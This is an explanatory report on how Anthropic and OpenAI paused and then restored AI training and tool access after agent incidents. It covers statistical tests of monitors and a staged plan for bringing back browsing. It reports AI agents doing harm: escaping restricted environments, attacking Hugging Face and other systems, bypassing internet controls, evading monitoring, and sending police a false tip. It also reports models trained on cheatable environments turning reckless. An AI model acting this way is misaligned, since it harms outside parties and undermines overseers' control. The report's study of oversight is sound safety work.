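The company had done something similar in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

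A developer could do the same with public tools by checking search, web fetch and code execution separately and restoring each when it passes. But people can still undermine the checks. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

Anthropic also tested its theory that things had gone wrong because environments that reward cheating make models reckless. It trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

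This is good evidence that such training can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the training caused the July incidents. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause. Fixing those environments is therefore a sensible condition for resuming training, but the company still needs the monitors.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI resumed work in stages after a two-week pause. It restarted some smaller training and evaluations first, and used them to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards while its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable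 tools in its research clusters, and it restored their ability to run code with tighter restrictions.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot despite the strengthened controls. OpenAI called this much less severe than some earlier incidents, but it stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before the pause could end, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and testers had to attack the system again, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

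These conditions are useful because someone else could check whether OpenAI had met them. Condon quotes a vaguer promise from the same week, to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. A plausible reason is that penalising a habit discourages it but does not prove that the model has lost it.

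OpenAI expected the run to halt automatically, but it did not, and people were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rule allowed half an hour for clearing a serious alert, although this one may not have met the rule's definition. Before the first stage, a developer that plans to restore a tool in stages should test whether it can stop a run.

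#### Customers and the end of the pause

OpenAI's statement did not make clear whether the pause affected customers, since "inference with tool-use" (running a trained model with access to tools) could include web search in ChatGPT. When the pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This suggests that the pause covered the company's own use and that customers kept their tools. Neither Condon nor Business Standard mentions a customer losing access to a tool.

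OpenAI resumed on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, counting from the incident. The wider pause started later, and lasted about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it, around 25 September.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings, which OpenAI says it fixed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI then resumed training in a narrower form, with internet access barred.

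OpenAI said the tests found no way onto the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. That does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. If the monitors notice an agent using an easy route, safety depends on how fast OpenAI can stop it. The company says it has improved its shutdown systems since September, but the improvement would be easier to judge if it published how long a shutdown takes.

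### What "reliably" should mean

On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, after previously cutting it only from some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. Southern reports that the cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like that in the cases it disclosed. In the meantime the company has taken some public evaluations offline, dropped others and limited what Claude can do with its web tools.

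Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products. It isn't clear whether the internal cutoff is still in force, because Anthropic set a condition for ending it rather than an end date.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new tools blocked all the disclosed cases. Anthropic was right to run this test, and a single failure would have been a strong reason to keep the internet off. But success is weak evidence that the tools would block new cases, because the company already knew about the disclosed ones. A filter that blocked only the websites in the report would also have stopped every disclosed case, but might have stopped nothing else.

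The disclosed cases are also the ones Anthropic found. If its scans and blocking tools overlook the same kind of behaviour, that behaviour will be missing from the test, and the score will look better than it should.

#### Twenty out of twenty

A fairer test uses cases that the engineers haven't seen. Suppose that a separate team collects 20 of them, the engineers finish the tool without looking, and the tool then blocks all 20. Let *q* be the chance that the tool blocks any one new case. If the cases are independent, the method used for leaks in a drill gives the lowest plausible value of *q*:

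*q*^20 = 0.05, so *q* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

The tool blocked all 20 unseen cases. This gives 95% confidence that it blocks at least about 86% of new cases like these, so it could still miss one in seven.

| Result on unseen cases | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 blocked | 69% |
| 19 of 20 blocked | 78% |
| 20 of 20 blocked | 86% |
| 59 of 59 blocked | 95% |
| 299 of 299 blocked | 99% |

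Replays can make a test look larger than it is. OpenAI notes that a model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour when staff replay a task. If they replay 20 tasks and the model misbehaves in only eight, the monitor has had only eight chances to catch it. Even if it catches all eight, the lower bound on its detection rate is 69%.

A developer also learns little from cases that are too similar. Twenty examples of one model submitting one kind of form are weak evidence of what a different model will do with a different tool. This matters more for customer misuse, because an abuser will deliberately look for something the filter hasn't handled before.

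Engineers can also pass the test by luck if they repeat it enough times. A tool that detects 86% of cases on average has about a 5% chance of blocking all 20 in a test set. If engineers make five adjustments that don't improve the tool and test each version on a fresh set of 20, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A published result should therefore include the failed attempts.

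Anthropic is still reviewing old records, so if it leaves the blocking tool unchanged for a while, it can test the tool on the new cases the review finds. The review should use a different method from the tool, or both may miss the same things.

#### False alarms and quiet weeks

A tool that blocked everything would also score 20 out of 20, so the condition needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a month and misbehave in 100 of them, and a tool catches 95 of those but wrongly stops 1% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers then receive 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. With 91% of alerts false, they will be tempted to dismiss the correct ones too.

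The required detection rate should depend on how much harm a miss could cause. A rate of 86% might be enough for a test that reads public web pages, where a second safeguard can catch some of the misses, but it would be far too low for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

After access is restored, three weeks without a reported problem also give the developer little reason for confidence, because a problem can go unnoticed for much longer. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working on example tasks. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

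### Calls for independent checks

The companies have mostly decided for themselves whether they met their own conditions. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". The technology site tbreak reports that she asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Mowshowitz welcomed the announcement but said details and follow-through matter.

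In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the repairs. They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

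In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its cyber incidents. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access is valuable because a company that chooses which records to share can unintentionally hide a problem.

Full investigations take too long to be required every time access is restored. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days at most. If every pause had to last two months, companies would be more reluctant to start one, and a public tool would stay unavailable to many people who need it.

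For a quicker check, an outside group could hold the unseen cases, run the test and publish the score. This might take a day or two if the group had prepared the cases in advance. The longer investigation could continue while the developer restored the tool in stages. The outside test would stop the developer from choosing easy cases or leaving out a bad result, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had found the cause.

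### Bringing browsing back in stages

Suppose a developer has cut web browsing for everyone because of customer misuse, and now has a new filter. The developer could restore the tool in this order.

| Stage | Who gets browsing | What they can do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff and outside testers | Read and submit forms on test sites | The filter passes on unseen cases, and the off switch works |
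| 2 | 1% of accounts | Read live pages | Abuse and false blocks stay below preset limits |
| 3 | 10%, then everyone | Read live pages | The same limits hold |
| 4 | 1%, then 10%, then everyone | Submit forms as well | Sampled submissions match what users asked for |

Restoring read access before write access makes most sense when the model itself is unreliable, because opening the wrong page usually does less damage than submitting the wrong form. When customers are using the model to look up home addresses, read access is what enables the harm, so the developer should restore approved sites first and sites that sell personal records last, or keep the latter blocked permanently.

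Customers the developer has already vetted are the safest choice for the first 1%, but they are unlikely to include the abusers, so finding no misuse among them proves little. A good compromise is to start with vetted customers to find technical faults, then use a random sample to measure misuse.

#### How long each stage should last

The length of a stage depends on how common the misuse was. Suppose the developer used to detect λ cases a day across the whole service, and a stage restores browsing to a share *f* of accounts. If the filter has changed nothing, the developer should expect λ*f* cases a day. When it expects three cases in total, the chance of seeing none by luck is *e*^−3, or about 5%. A stage without any abuse is therefore reasonably convincing only if it lasts at least

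*t* = 3 ÷ (λ*f*) days

| Share of accounts | Misuse that happened 200 times a day | Misuse that happened once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 days | 300 weeks |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 30 weeks |
| 50% | 43 minutes | 6 weeks |

A small first stage can therefore test a filter against common misuse within days, but it can't show that a rare danger has gone. The developer has to guard against rare dangers by testing before access is restored and by cutting it off again quickly if needed.

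The calculation also assumes that misuse is spread evenly across accounts. If five accounts made all 200 abusive searches a day, a random 1% of accounts would include none of the five about 95% of the time. Abusers may also stay away until everyone has the tool back. The developer should treat these times as minimums and keep watching closely after the last stage.

#### When to stop again

Before each stage begins, the developer should write down the conditions that would end it. For example, it might switch browsing off again after one confirmed case of someone using it to find a threatened person, or if abuse rises above a tenth of its old rate. It should also end the stage if the monitor fails, because nobody would know whether abuse was rising.

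The person on duty should be able to go back a stage without asking anyone, but should need a named manager's approval to move forward. Software can trigger some of these stops, but someone has to be responsible when it doesn't, as OpenAI found in September. After a stop, the developer should repair the fault and restart the stage from the beginning.

Repairs also need enough staff, or a temporary restriction may drag on as Browse with Bing's did. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. That requirement gave the engineers a personal reason to finish the work. It might also tempt a team to declare success too soon, so someone outside the team should check the result.

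Some parts of a tool may be better left off permanently. A developer could restore ordinary browsing but still refuse to compile private people's addresses in bulk, because few legitimate users would miss this function and the harm to victims could be severe. The developer should tell customers that the decision is final so they don't keep waiting.

### The published review

A review should give outsiders enough information to judge how well the restriction and the return of access went. It should include the dates of the first warning, the decision to restrict, the last call that got through, and each stage of restoring access. It should also include the test results with the number of unseen cases, any surfaces the developer forgot, and an estimate of how many harmless tasks failed.

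The developer has to leave some details out, such as a flaw that attackers could still use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that other companies would decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. That is fair to the companies, but it shouldn't delay private warnings. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. If customers who misused the model had collected people's addresses, the developer should warn those people as soon as it can identify them, without waiting for the public review.

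OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so the public could not question the decision beforehand. A developer restoring a public tool should publish a first review before the final stage, while outsiders can still point out gaps. It will probably have to correct that review later. Anthropic, for example, revisited its three July incidents in September, when it disclosed a fourth.
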